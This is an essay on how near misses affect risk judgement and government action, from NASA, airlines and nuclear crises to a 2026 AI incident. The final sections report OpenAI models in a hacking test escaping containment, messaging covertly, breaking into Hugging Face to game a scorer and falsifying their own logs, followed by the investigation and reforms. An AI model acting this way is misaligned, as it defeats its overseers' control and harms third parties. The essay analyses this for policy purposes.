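Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space project. In different versions, the manager's decisions ended in success, failure, or a near miss in which only luck prevented failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and lower after a failure.

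Dillon and Tinsley also had people operate a simulated Mars rover day by day. Everyone saw the same data on how storms damage the wheels, but only one group got an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 Harvard Business Review article by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, reports that the forecast put the chance of a severe storm at 95%, and that such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. About three-quarters of those who knew that the rover had survived earlier storms drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

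The drivers might have been right to feel safer, since a rover that keeps surviving storms may be sturdier than its makers thought. But if the 40% figure is right, a rover will still survive three storms about 22% of the time, so a short run of successes is weak evidence against it. Dillon and Tinsley also tested this explanation and concluded that people felt less danger without necessarily lowering their probability estimates. They suggest that people get the number by following a rule and the feeling by association. Someone who remembers storms that did no damage can repeat "40%" correctly and still feel safe, and in the experiment people's choices followed the feeling.

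Expertise does not seem to help much. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* summarises a 2011 study in which Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin tested members of the public and specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters. In both groups, people who in the scenario had escaped a flood by chance bought less insurance than people with no such history, and some bought none. People who had escaped an earlier hurricane were also less willing to evacuate before the next one.

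### Disasters avoided and disasters that almost happened

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risk after a near miss they saw as a disaster avoided, which the paper calls "resilient". Near misses they saw as a disaster that almost happened, which it calls "vulnerable", counteracted this effect. The pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

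People can read the same storm as a warning or as reassurance. A family whose house comes through undamaged may conclude that the house is safe. If a falling tree crushes an empty car next door, they are more likely to think about who could have been inside. In *Close encounters*, Dillon explains that risk combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be, and that near misses seem to change how people picture the danger more than how likely they think it is.

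In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) repeated the comparison with a hurricane threat. Participants who read about an earlier near miss that caused no damage were less likely to protect themselves than those who read about one that caused obvious harm, or about no near miss. The groups did not differ in their general appetite for risk, but those who read about the harmless near miss were more optimistic. That optimism statistically accounted for at least part of the difference in their choices.

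Most of this work comes from one small group of researchers, and most of the choices in it were hypothetical. Evidence from real storms is weaker. Dillon acknowledges a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of people in South Carolina. Many of them had evacuated in 1996 for Hurricane Bertha, which missed them. When Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast later that year, the false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to evacuate.

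*Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) reports a newer field study that followed people through a near miss. Interviewers telephoned 871 residents of flood-prone parts of Florida between 29 August and 2 September 2019, as the storm approached. Dorian never made landfall in Florida, and several months later 255 of the same people answered a second survey. Their average worry about flooding had fallen from 2.6 to 2.4 (*p* = 0.017), but their estimates of the probability of a flood and of the damage it would do had not changed significantly.

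That matches the laboratory finding that people's feelings about a risk change while their numerical estimates of it do not, but the drop was small. The first survey also took place during an emergency, and there was no earlier measurement to compare it with. Worry may have risen as the hurricane approached and then returned to normal, which would not mean that the near miss had made anyone complacent. The respondents were also much older and better educated than the coastal population, and only 12% of the people approached agreed to the first interview.

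The Dorian survey gives better evidence that people's estimate of a risk can differ from how they feel about it. During the threat, about 80% of respondents put the yearly chance of a flood at their home at 1 in 100 or higher. Yet 54% thought the chance was too low for them to be concerned about the consequences.

### Which near misses airlines learned from

Companies might do better than householders because they keep records and employ safety staff. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, tested this using data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007. They used fixed-effects Poisson regression, a method for counts of rare events that compares each airline with its own record at other times. Lasting differences in how careful airlines are therefore cannot explain the result.

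Airlines became safer after their own accidents and those of other companies. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after incidents without clear signs of serious danger. In *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (The Daily Universe, 2016), Madsen said that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does, but apparently benign ones "might be slipping through the cracks".

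NASA's confidential reporting system was open throughout those years, so having a place to send warnings was evidently not enough. The airline results support the experiments in a setting with real stakes, but they don't show what managers were thinking. Regulators also press airlines harder after a frightening incident, which could explain some of the improvement.

### How NASA got used to damage

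The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had first found a partly burned O-ring after the shuttle program's second flight, in 1981.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, responded to burn damage on the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints. The design allowed for no burning at all, so the damage broke NASA's own standard. The engineers investigated, calculated how much of a ring could burn away before the seal failed, pointed out that a second ring stood behind the first, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When later flights caused worse damage, they found reasons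 to accept that too. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", in which a group gradually comes to regard as normal something its own rules once excluded.

In Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch, the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's procedures, and each decision looked reasonable beside the one before it. She disagreed with the many people who believed that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. The schedule affected decisions through assumptions that everyone had come to take for granted.

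The night before *Challenger*'s launch, Thiokol's engineers advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The discussion of temperature had focused on the flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no clear link between temperature and damage. When the presidential commission on the accident included the flights without damage, it found that all four launches with a joint temperature below 65°F had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty warmer launches. *Challenger* took off in much colder weather than any of them.

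NASA redesigned the joint but later became used to a different fault. Foam insulation repeatedly broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch and hit the orbiter. According to Engineers Ireland, this worried engineers at first, but each safe return made them and their managers more comfortable, until they took the strikes as evidence that a catastrophe was unlikely. On 1 February 2003, *Columbia* broke up during re-entry because foam had damaged its left wing, and another seven astronauts died. According to Design World's report on research by Madsen, *Columbia* flew when NASA staff were recording few near misses. They had recorded more, and made better use of them, when leaders stressed both safety and the importance of the project.

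Ignored warnings are easy to find after a disaster. Tinsley (2023) writes in *Lessons learned in blood* that near misses precede many, if not most, man-made disasters. That does not tell us how many near misses lead to a disaster, because few people investigate the faults that organisations accept and that never lead to harm. To judge whether someone misread a near miss, we need to know what they should have concluded from it.

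### What a rational observer should conclude

A near miss shows that the danger is real, which suggests a higher risk of disaster, but also that a safeguard held, which suggests a lower one. Let *h* be the chance that a dangerous event happens in a given year, and *q* the chance that the safeguard fails when the event happens. If the two are independent, the yearly chance of disaster is *h* × *q*.

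Suppose an observer thinks *h* is equally likely to be 20% or 1%, and *q* is equally likely to be 5% (a strong safeguard) or 50% (a weak one). The averages are 10.5% and 27.5%, so the observer puts the chance of disaster at about 2.9% a year.

Then a dangerous event happens and the safeguard holds. The observer updates by Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to the possibilities that made this outcome more likely. The event was twenty times as likely if *h* is 20% as if it is 1%, so the probability of the higher figure rises from 50% to about 95%, and the average of *h* rises to 19.1%. A strong safeguard holds 95% of the time and a weak one 50%, so the probability that the safeguard is strong rises to about 66%, and the average of *q* falls to 20.5%. Multiplying the new averages gives 3.9%.

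The observer should therefore be more worried than before. Someone who noticed only that the safeguard held would have lowered the estimate to 2.2%, and someone who noticed only the danger would have raised it to 5.3%.

Whether the estimate rises or falls depends on what the observer was unsure about beforehand. The new estimate divided by the old one is

(1 + Var(*h*) / *h̄*²) × (1 − Var(*q*) / [*q̄*(1 − *q̄*)]),

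where *h̄* and *q̄* are the averages before the event and Var is the variance, a measure of uncertainty. Here that is 1.82 × 0.75, or about 1.36. An observer who already knew that *h* was 20% would learn only about the safeguard, and would be right to lower the estimate from 5.5% to 4.1%. But if known odds decided the outcome, as with a coin toss, then surviving reveals nothing about *q*. The second factor is 1, and the near miss is bad news or no news at all. That is why it was a mistake for participants in the rover experiment to feel safer if they still believed the 40% figure.

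Repeated near misses are different, because after the first one or two the observer has little left to learn about the danger. If the same thing happens once a year for three years, the estimates move as follows:

| | Average *h* | Average *q* | Yearly chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any near miss | 10.5% | 27.5% | 2.9% |
| After one | 19.1% | 20.5% | 3.9% |
| After two | 20.0% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
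| After three | 20.0% | 10.7% | 2.1% |

By the third year the observer should be less worried than at the start. NASA's growing confidence would therefore have been justified if the safeguard had held completely every time and the conditions had stayed the same. But the O-rings were coming back burned, which was evidence of a weak safeguard, and Challenger's last launch took place in colder weather than any earlier launch.

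### Do governments react in the same way?

Some of this evidence concerns government, because staff at NASA, a federal agency, took part in the 2008 experiments. There is also no reason to think that presidents and generals are immune to a feeling that affected specialists in risk.

The nuclear record roughly fits the two readings. Strategic Air Command kept its armed bombers flying after Goldsboro, where no bomb went off, but ended the flights after Thule, where plutonium contaminated the ice. The Cuban crisis was also easy to see as a disaster that almost happened. These readings may have contributed to the response in each case, but Danish anger after Thule and the two leaders' other reasons to negotiate after Cuba would probably have produced much of it on their own.

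Governments differ from householders and airlines in ways that could weaken or strengthen the effect. A cabinet decides as a group, and its members may have lived through different near misses. Dillon lists as an open question which reading prevails when people reassured by near misses confer with people alarmed by them. Airlines fly often enough to tell from their own accident figures whether they have become careless. A nuclear command has no such figures, and Sagan's history suggests that it may learn little from the incidents it does have.

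Secrecy leaves even less to learn from. Chatham House argues that it "inhibits both accountability and organizational learning", and that governments often play down the seriousness of the accidents they do disclose. One exception came in August 2007, when an American bomber crew flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing they were on board. Nobody was hurt, but the story soon reached the press. The Air Force changed its handling rules and began putting placards on nuclear weapons in storage. The following June, after a second blunder involving missile parts sent to Taiwan, Defense Secretary Robert Gates removed the service's civilian head and its top general. By contrast, participants in the 2008 experiment were much more forgiving of managers who avoided failure by luck.

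Officials may also understand a near miss correctly but describe it differently in public. When the Soviet and American governments quarrelled over the false alarm of November 1979, each had a political reason for its interpretation. Experiments on honest misjudgement are of little help in explaining such a dispute or predicting what AI companies will say after an incident.

It seems possible to correct an honest misreading. In further experiments, MBA students and NASA managers examined near misses more critically after reading messages that stressed accountability, caution or the importance of the project. For nuclear policy, Chatham House (2023) recommends exercises such as the "premortem", in which planners imagine that their plan has already failed and explain why. After a near miss, the exercise would make officials describe the disaster that almost happened, and people in the experiments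 were more careful when they saw a near miss that way.

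## How quickly does action follow, and under what conditions?

Even a government that correctly interprets a near miss may take years to act on it. In the cases described so far, the time from an event to a signed international agreement ranged from five months to more than five years.

| Event | Response | Event to signature | Event to operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Notification convention | 153 days | 184 days |
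| Cuban crisis, ended October 1962 | Hotline | 235 days | 306 days |
| Cuban crisis, ended October 1962 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | 281 days | 347 days |
| Brasstacks exercise, January 1987 | India–Pakistan non-attack pact | 23 months | 5 years |
| Thule crash, January 1968 | US–Soviet accidents agreement | 3 years 8 months | 3 years 8 months |
| Able Archer, November 1983 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | 3 years 10 months | Over 4 years |
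| *Walker* collisions, May 1967 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | 5 years | 5 years |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Joint Data Exchange Center | 5 years 4 months | Never opened |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | INPO | None needed | About 9 months |
| NORAD false alarm, November 1979 | Separate test centre | None needed | 10 months |
| TWA crash, December 1974 | NASA's reporting system | None needed | 16 months |

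An average of these intervals would make governments look quicker than they are, because the table leaves out events that led to no new agreement or institution. These include the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the Kargil war and India's stray missile of 2022.

The three fastest agreements followed Cuba and Chernobyl. Every other international agreement in the table came at least 23 months after its event, and by then something else had usually happened that made agreement easier. The SALT talks had begun before the accidents agreement, Gorbachev had taken power before the risk reduction centres, and fear of computer failures in 2000 had revived the plan for a data centre.

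A long interval between an event and an agreement is also weaker evidence that the event mattered. From 1963 to 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a nuclear or naval agreement about once every two years. If they had signed at random moments at that rate, the chance of at least one agreement in the five years after any given date would have been 1 − e^(−2.5), or about 92%, compared with about 28% for eight months. The real signings came in clusters, which lowers both figures, but the dates alone are still not enough to connect a treaty with an accident five years earlier.

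### Where the time went

Negotiators spent little of this time drafting. They opened the final test-ban talks in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and initialled the treaty ten days later, according to EBSCO's *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Signed*. Experts drafted both Chernobyl conventions in less than four weeks. Naval staffs settled the Incidents at Sea Agreement in two nine-day sessions. The encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this speed to their practical approach and to keeping politics out of the talks.

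The Incidents at Sea Agreement came sixty months after the *Walker* collisions, and most of that time was spent waiting for the Soviet Union to agree to talks. The United States proposed them after ten months, and the Soviet Union accepted thirty-two months later.

The fastest agreements concluded efforts that had begun years earlier. National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* dates the first test-ban negotiations to a United Nations subcommittee in May 1955, so the treaty came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis but more than eight years after talks began. The Option Space recounts a similar history for the ozone layer. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. The chemical industry fought off regulation for a decade. Scientists discovered the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed the Montreal Protocol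 two years later, thirteen years after the warning. By then the UN's environment programme had prepared the negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and come to accept regulation.

The hotline, the test ban and the notification convention were each in operation within eleven weeks of signing. The data centre, however, needed a building and an agreement on who would pay for accidents. A State Department (2008) cable shows American and Russian delegations still arguing over liability and taxes in June 2008, eight years after their presidents signed the memorandum.

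### Seven possible conditions

The Option Space's study of warning shots proposes five conditions that make an international agreement more likely: an existing institution with the expertise and standing to bring governments together, clear evidence of what caused the event, harm that crosses borders, political incentives that favour cooperation, and a solution that is ready.

Scharre and Lamberth argue that whether arms control succeeds depends on how much states want it and how feasible it is. They say little about timing, but their account helps explain which proposals a frightened government will accept.

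The two accounts and the cases suggest seven conditions to test:

- someone has already drafted a proposal;
- the parties have a forum in which to discuss it;
- people know what went wrong, and the proposal addresses it;
- both sides believe the danger threatens them;
- the leaders are personally alarmed;
- the measure costs each side little in money or military advantage;
- each side can check what the other is doing.

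Political incentives are not on this list because they are hard to judge independently of the outcome. If two governments sign, an observer can always conclude that their incentives were aligned, and if they don't, that they weren't. The other conditions carry some of the same risk, but one can usually look for evidence of them that predates the outcome.

### How the conditions fare

The next table applies the conditions to five agreements that governments reached and four that they failed to reach or carry out. The scores are judgements, and some could reasonably go the other way.

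| Measure | Ready proposal | Forum | Clear cause | Shared danger | Alarmed leaders | Low cost | Checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reached** | | | | | | | |
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limited test ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
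| Notification convention, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| **Not reached or not carried out** | | | | | | | |
| Full test ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Notification convention after Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Joint Data Exchange Center | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Wider India–Pakistan notification after 2022 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

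Shared danger is the condition most likely to be necessary. It was present in all five successes, and its absence after Three Mile Island is the most likely reason the IAEA's members rejected a notification convention then but adopted one after Chernobyl. But shared danger was not enough to get the data centre built, even though the White House memorandum of 2000 cited the risk of false missile warnings as a reason for it.

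States seem to respond quickly to a near miss only when they have to give up little, though they sometimes give up more in other arms control agreements. The INF Treaty, for example, required both sides to destroy valuable missiles, but it came out of a thaw in relations rather than a near miss. In 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, American and Soviet leaders agreed to a partial test ban but not a full one. A full ban would have restricted them more and been harder to verify, so it is unclear from this comparison which obstacle mattered more.

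Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. It has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers that state's security. Khrushchev, for example, feared what inspectors would see. The problem hardly arises for a hotline or a promise to report accidents, since neither requires a state to expose its forces. Both governments signed the 1971 accidents agreement even though it had no means of verification. Verification therefore seems necessary when states give up something they value and fear that a rival will cheat. Even then, inspectors are not always needed, since Scharre and Lamberth found that states often rely on their own satellites or other means of observation.

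A ready proposal and an existing forum mainly save time. The hotline had both. American and Soviet diplomats were already meeting in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, and the same delegates signed the agreement there. In 1971 a working group of the SALT delegations negotiated the hotline's satellite links, according to *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984). The navies started with neither a proposal nor a forum and still reached an agreement, but it took five years.

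Forums can also go years without producing anything, as the test-ban talks did. The World Health Organization existed long before Covid-19, but its members took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which they adopted in 2025. The agreement has no direct enforcement power, and the United States is not part of it.

According to *The Option Space*, disputes over the origin of Covid-19 made cooperation harder, whereas after Chernobyl the source of the fallout was obvious. That is plausible, but a clear cause does not always lead to a treaty. Engineers understood the faults at Three Mile Island and in NORAD's computers well enough, and no treaty followed. A crisis can also lead to a treaty on something that did not cause it, as when the Cuban missile crisis helped bring about a nuclear test ban.

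Alarm among leaders may help most when a proposal is stuck, as the hotline proposal was in 1962. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, a Perry World House commentary, warns that the concern that moved Cold War negotiators becomes harder to recreate the longer nuclear weapons go unused. Losing that concern would matter less for modest measures, since naval officers reached the Incidents at Sea Agreement without a frightened president. Alarm also did not bring quick results after India and Pakistan came close to war in 2002, and they took more than three years to sign anything.

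Clear rules, which Scharre and Lamberth consider essential for limiting weapons, also mattered less for the hotline. In its working paper of December 1962, the United States saw no need to list every situation in which leaders might use the line, according to the history printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963). It proposed only that they generally keep it for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy. A treaty banning something would have had to define it much more carefully.

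Governments can act without a near miss. The Option Space notes that they negotiated the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty before any major disaster had occurred in Antarctica or outer space.

### What nine cases cannot show

Nine cases are too few to work out how much each of the seven conditions contributed. If each condition is either present or absent, they can combine in 128 ways, and nine cases can cover at most nine of those. Several conditions also tend to occur together. For example, a cheap measure is often easy to check, and a government that sees itself in danger is more likely to have a proposal ready.

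It is also risky to call a condition necessary because all five successes had it. Even if 45% of all successful agreements lacked the condition, the probability of finding it in five out of five would be 0.55⁵, or about 5%. That calculation assumes independent cases drawn at random, but the hotline and the test ban came from the same crisis, and people remember most of these cases because something came of them. The Option Space chose its own cases partly because writers on AI often cite them, and it calls its findings a rough map rather than a predictive model.

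The cases also influenced one another. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's summary of his work, the historian David Winkler traced the collisions of the 1960s partly to the Soviet navy's expansion after the Cuban crisis. That crisis may therefore have contributed both to the hotline and, through the naval build-up, to the dangers that the Incidents at Sea Agreement later addressed. Treating the two agreements as separate tests hides this connection.

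The intervals also depend on the choice of starting event. The encyclopedia entry on the Incidents at Sea Agreement emphasises a collision in April 1970 instead of those in 1967. Counting from 1970 would cut the interval from five years to about two.

### Larger studies

There seems to be no published statistical test of whether near misses make later agreements more likely, but a few studies come close.

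Bonin (2016), in *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind*, compared 37 periods in which a particular pair of leaders governed two nuclear rivals, such as Kennedy and Khrushchev. He scored each period from 0 to 1 on its arms control commitments and on five possible conditions, including hostility and the balance of nuclear forces. To test whether a condition is necessary, his method calculates

Σ min(*x*, *y*) / Σ *y*,

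where *x* is a period's score on the condition and *y* its score on arms control. The result is 1 if arms control never scores higher than the condition, and Bonin required at least 0.9. None of the conditions reached that level for arms control. A rough balance of nuclear forces came closest, with 0.83, while hostility scored only 0.52.

Bonin nevertheless concluded that hostility can sometimes open the way to modest measures, as it did for Kennedy and Khrushchev and later for India and Pakistan. His scores don't support the stronger claim that hostility makes arms control more likely. With 0.6 as the threshold for both hostility and arms control, six of the ten hostile periods had arms control, compared with ten of the 27 calmer ones. But 18 of the 37 periods, including 16 of the calmer ones, involved China, which never reached the arms control threshold with any rival. Without China, six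 of eight hostile periods and ten of eleven calmer ones had arms control. All five periods with reductions in weapons were among the calmer ones.

These figures still do not test the effect of a single crisis, because Bonin measured hostility as a weighted average over ten years and gave leaders some credit for keeping agreements their predecessors had signed.

*Arms control agreements*, a University of Rochester thesis on treaties from 1816 to 1987, found that fewer serious disputes tended to precede treaties limiting weapons than treaties on the conduct of war. This suggests that limits usually come in quieter times. But the thesis compared two kinds of treaty, and testing the effect of near misses would also require looking at periods that produced no treaty.

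New leaders may matter more than crises. Vaynman (2014), in *Enemies in Agreement*, studied agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007 and found that changes of leadership and public unrest both made an agreement more likely. In a later book of the same title, Vaynman explains that a government which is sure its rival will cheat sees no point in negotiating. A change of leadership makes it less sure, so it may risk a deal with strong monitoring. Governments that already trust each other may respond to the same uncertainty by putting an informal understanding into writing, with lighter monitoring.

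Vaynman's results fit several of the slower agreements. Gorbachev had replaced an older generation before the INF Treaty, and Bhutto had just taken office when India and Pakistan signed their non-attack pact. The results may also help explain why action came so quickly after Chernobyl, which exploded thirteen months after Gorbachev came to power. They don't fit the 1963 agreements well, because Kennedy and Khrushchev had dealt with each other for more than two years by then. A crisis might have a similar effect if it made each leader less certain that the other was reckless, but Vaynman's results concern political change inside countries.

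Other recent work looks at different causes. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* compares 22 cases by features such as great-power rivalry and demilitarised zones. Tobias Risse found that smaller states support arms control less when they have a major power as a rival, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control*.

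Researchers could test directly whether governments were more likely to sign a pending arms control proposal in the year after a near miss than in other years. *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, by the political scientist Sarah Kreps, provides part of the data. It lists every arms control agreement proposed since 1945, including the failed proposals the test requires, with any dates of signature and entry into force. A list of near misses would be harder to get, because someone would have to compile it without knowing what followed them, and secrecy would leave gaps in it.

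## What followed the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026?

AI now has a case of its own. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an unusually automated attacker had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the attacker was a group of its own models. While OpenAI was testing how well they could hack, the models left the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass the test.

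The immediate harm was limited. The models took some private data and credentials from Hugging Face but, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. This was a loss-of-control incident, because the models acted outside their limits for days before OpenAI stopped them. It was probably not a near-catastrophe, since there is no sign that a national disaster was close, and OpenAI's own term, "warning shot", fits better.

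### What the investigators found

OpenAI invited three researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents (separate running copies of the models) had discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

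Flaws in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible. The agents looked for a way to trick the automated scorer, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway, while others refused. None of this helped them, because they were trying to get past a check that was not in OpenAI's version of the scorer.

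The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained false entries, and all of these entries were small trials. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a blog post that deceiving humans rarely seemed to be the agents' goal.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That left out the first unauthorised messages in May and the last week of the models' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which lasted until 19 July. OpenAI also excluded the quality of its safeguards and planned repairs. The investigators spent six days at the company. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied for much of the analysis on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reports that one of the models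 the investigators used had taken part in the incident, and that they never had access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents.

OpenAI could also remove unpublished information from the report. The investigators say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The investigators also acknowledge that a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

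METR has called for deeper inquiries. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR thinks a thorough inquiry would need complete records, interviews with staff, searches of the training data and the ability to run every model involved.

### The warnings that OpenAI missed

A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board in late May, more than six weeks before the attack, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a second team, following up an automated alert, found more evidence, according to Jackson and Ford. An outage then led to a security investigation on 5 July. The security team repaired the affected service, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. The agents had built a new message board by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face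 on 11 July. OpenAI did not connect the two events until 20 July.

In the 1970s, United's warning about Dulles never reached TWA, and a warning about a stuck valve never reached Three Mile Island. Unlike those warnings, OpenAI's only had to reach people within the same company.

OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running it on these tests. The company later estimated that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is OpenAI's own, and the company had built that version with the incident in mind.

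### Why no law required disclosure

Booth reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to report an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Gomez, Harré and colleagues read SB 53 more narrowly, as applying in most cases only after actual harm. The break-in at Hugging Face meets neither standard.

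SB 53's exception for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls may be more relevant, since the agents tried to falsify their records. But OpenAI could have argued that the law did not mean this kind of deception, because the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer.

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, wrote that OpenAI "chose to disclose this crime" and that the law should require disclosure. He said the version the legislature passed would have done so, and he blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker version the governor signed.

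OpenAI also had less choice than it seems, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to the police. A focusing event has to reach the public, and this one did largely because the agents broke into another company's systems. Otherwise, people outside OpenAI might never have heard about it. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company.

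### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first responded with internal fixes. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was tightening controls on its research systems, even though this would slow its work somewhat. It deactivated the unreleased model and restricted access to it. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which models learn from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. On 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

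OpenAI now requires software to monitor the reasoning of its more capable models in all training and testing that involves tools. When the software raises one of its most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also promised clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop or restart a run. It is changing its training to reward models for recognising an impossible task and stopping.

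These measures address the failures of May to July fairly directly. The monitoring covers tests that nobody had been watching, and the new rules might have gotten the late-May sighting to someone who could act on it. But outsiders have not confirmed that the measures work. NORAD's repairs after 1980 also sensibly addressed known faults, and officials still expected new ones.

### A channel with China

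Trump and Xi agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in mid-May. On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in New York and proposed an AI incident alert system. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not part of the talks.

On 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries had established the dialogue and agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which nearly match. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The American text also uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese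 text uses "AI".

On 10 November Bessent said that Trump and Xi's upcoming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met there, but it is unclear whether they settled anything about AI, or whether the November exchange took place.

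EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published the day before the Shenzhen summit began, found no public statement on who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after one government sent a warning. The 1963 hotline memorandum, by contrast, had an annex specifying the cable route, the equipment and who would pay for what.

The choice of agencies may affect whether the channel is useful. The National Security Council and the State Department led the earlier talks on AI for the United States, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Treasury now leads, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the September discussion within consultations on trade. Treasury officials know their Chinese counterparts well, but testing AI models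 is not their job. A link to trade could also make the channel easier to suspend in a trade dispute, as China suspended military talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' approval will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each country also has agencies that can evaluate models, decide what counts as an incident and authorise a response. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) similarly want senior officials to bring technical experts with them, and cite a 2024 meeting in Geneva that stalled.

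### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

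- Internal controls should monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. They should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team should check that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

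Public companies already organise their financial accounts in much this way, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and oversight by a board committee. The accord therefore needed no new idea, which may partly explain how six competitors could agree on it.

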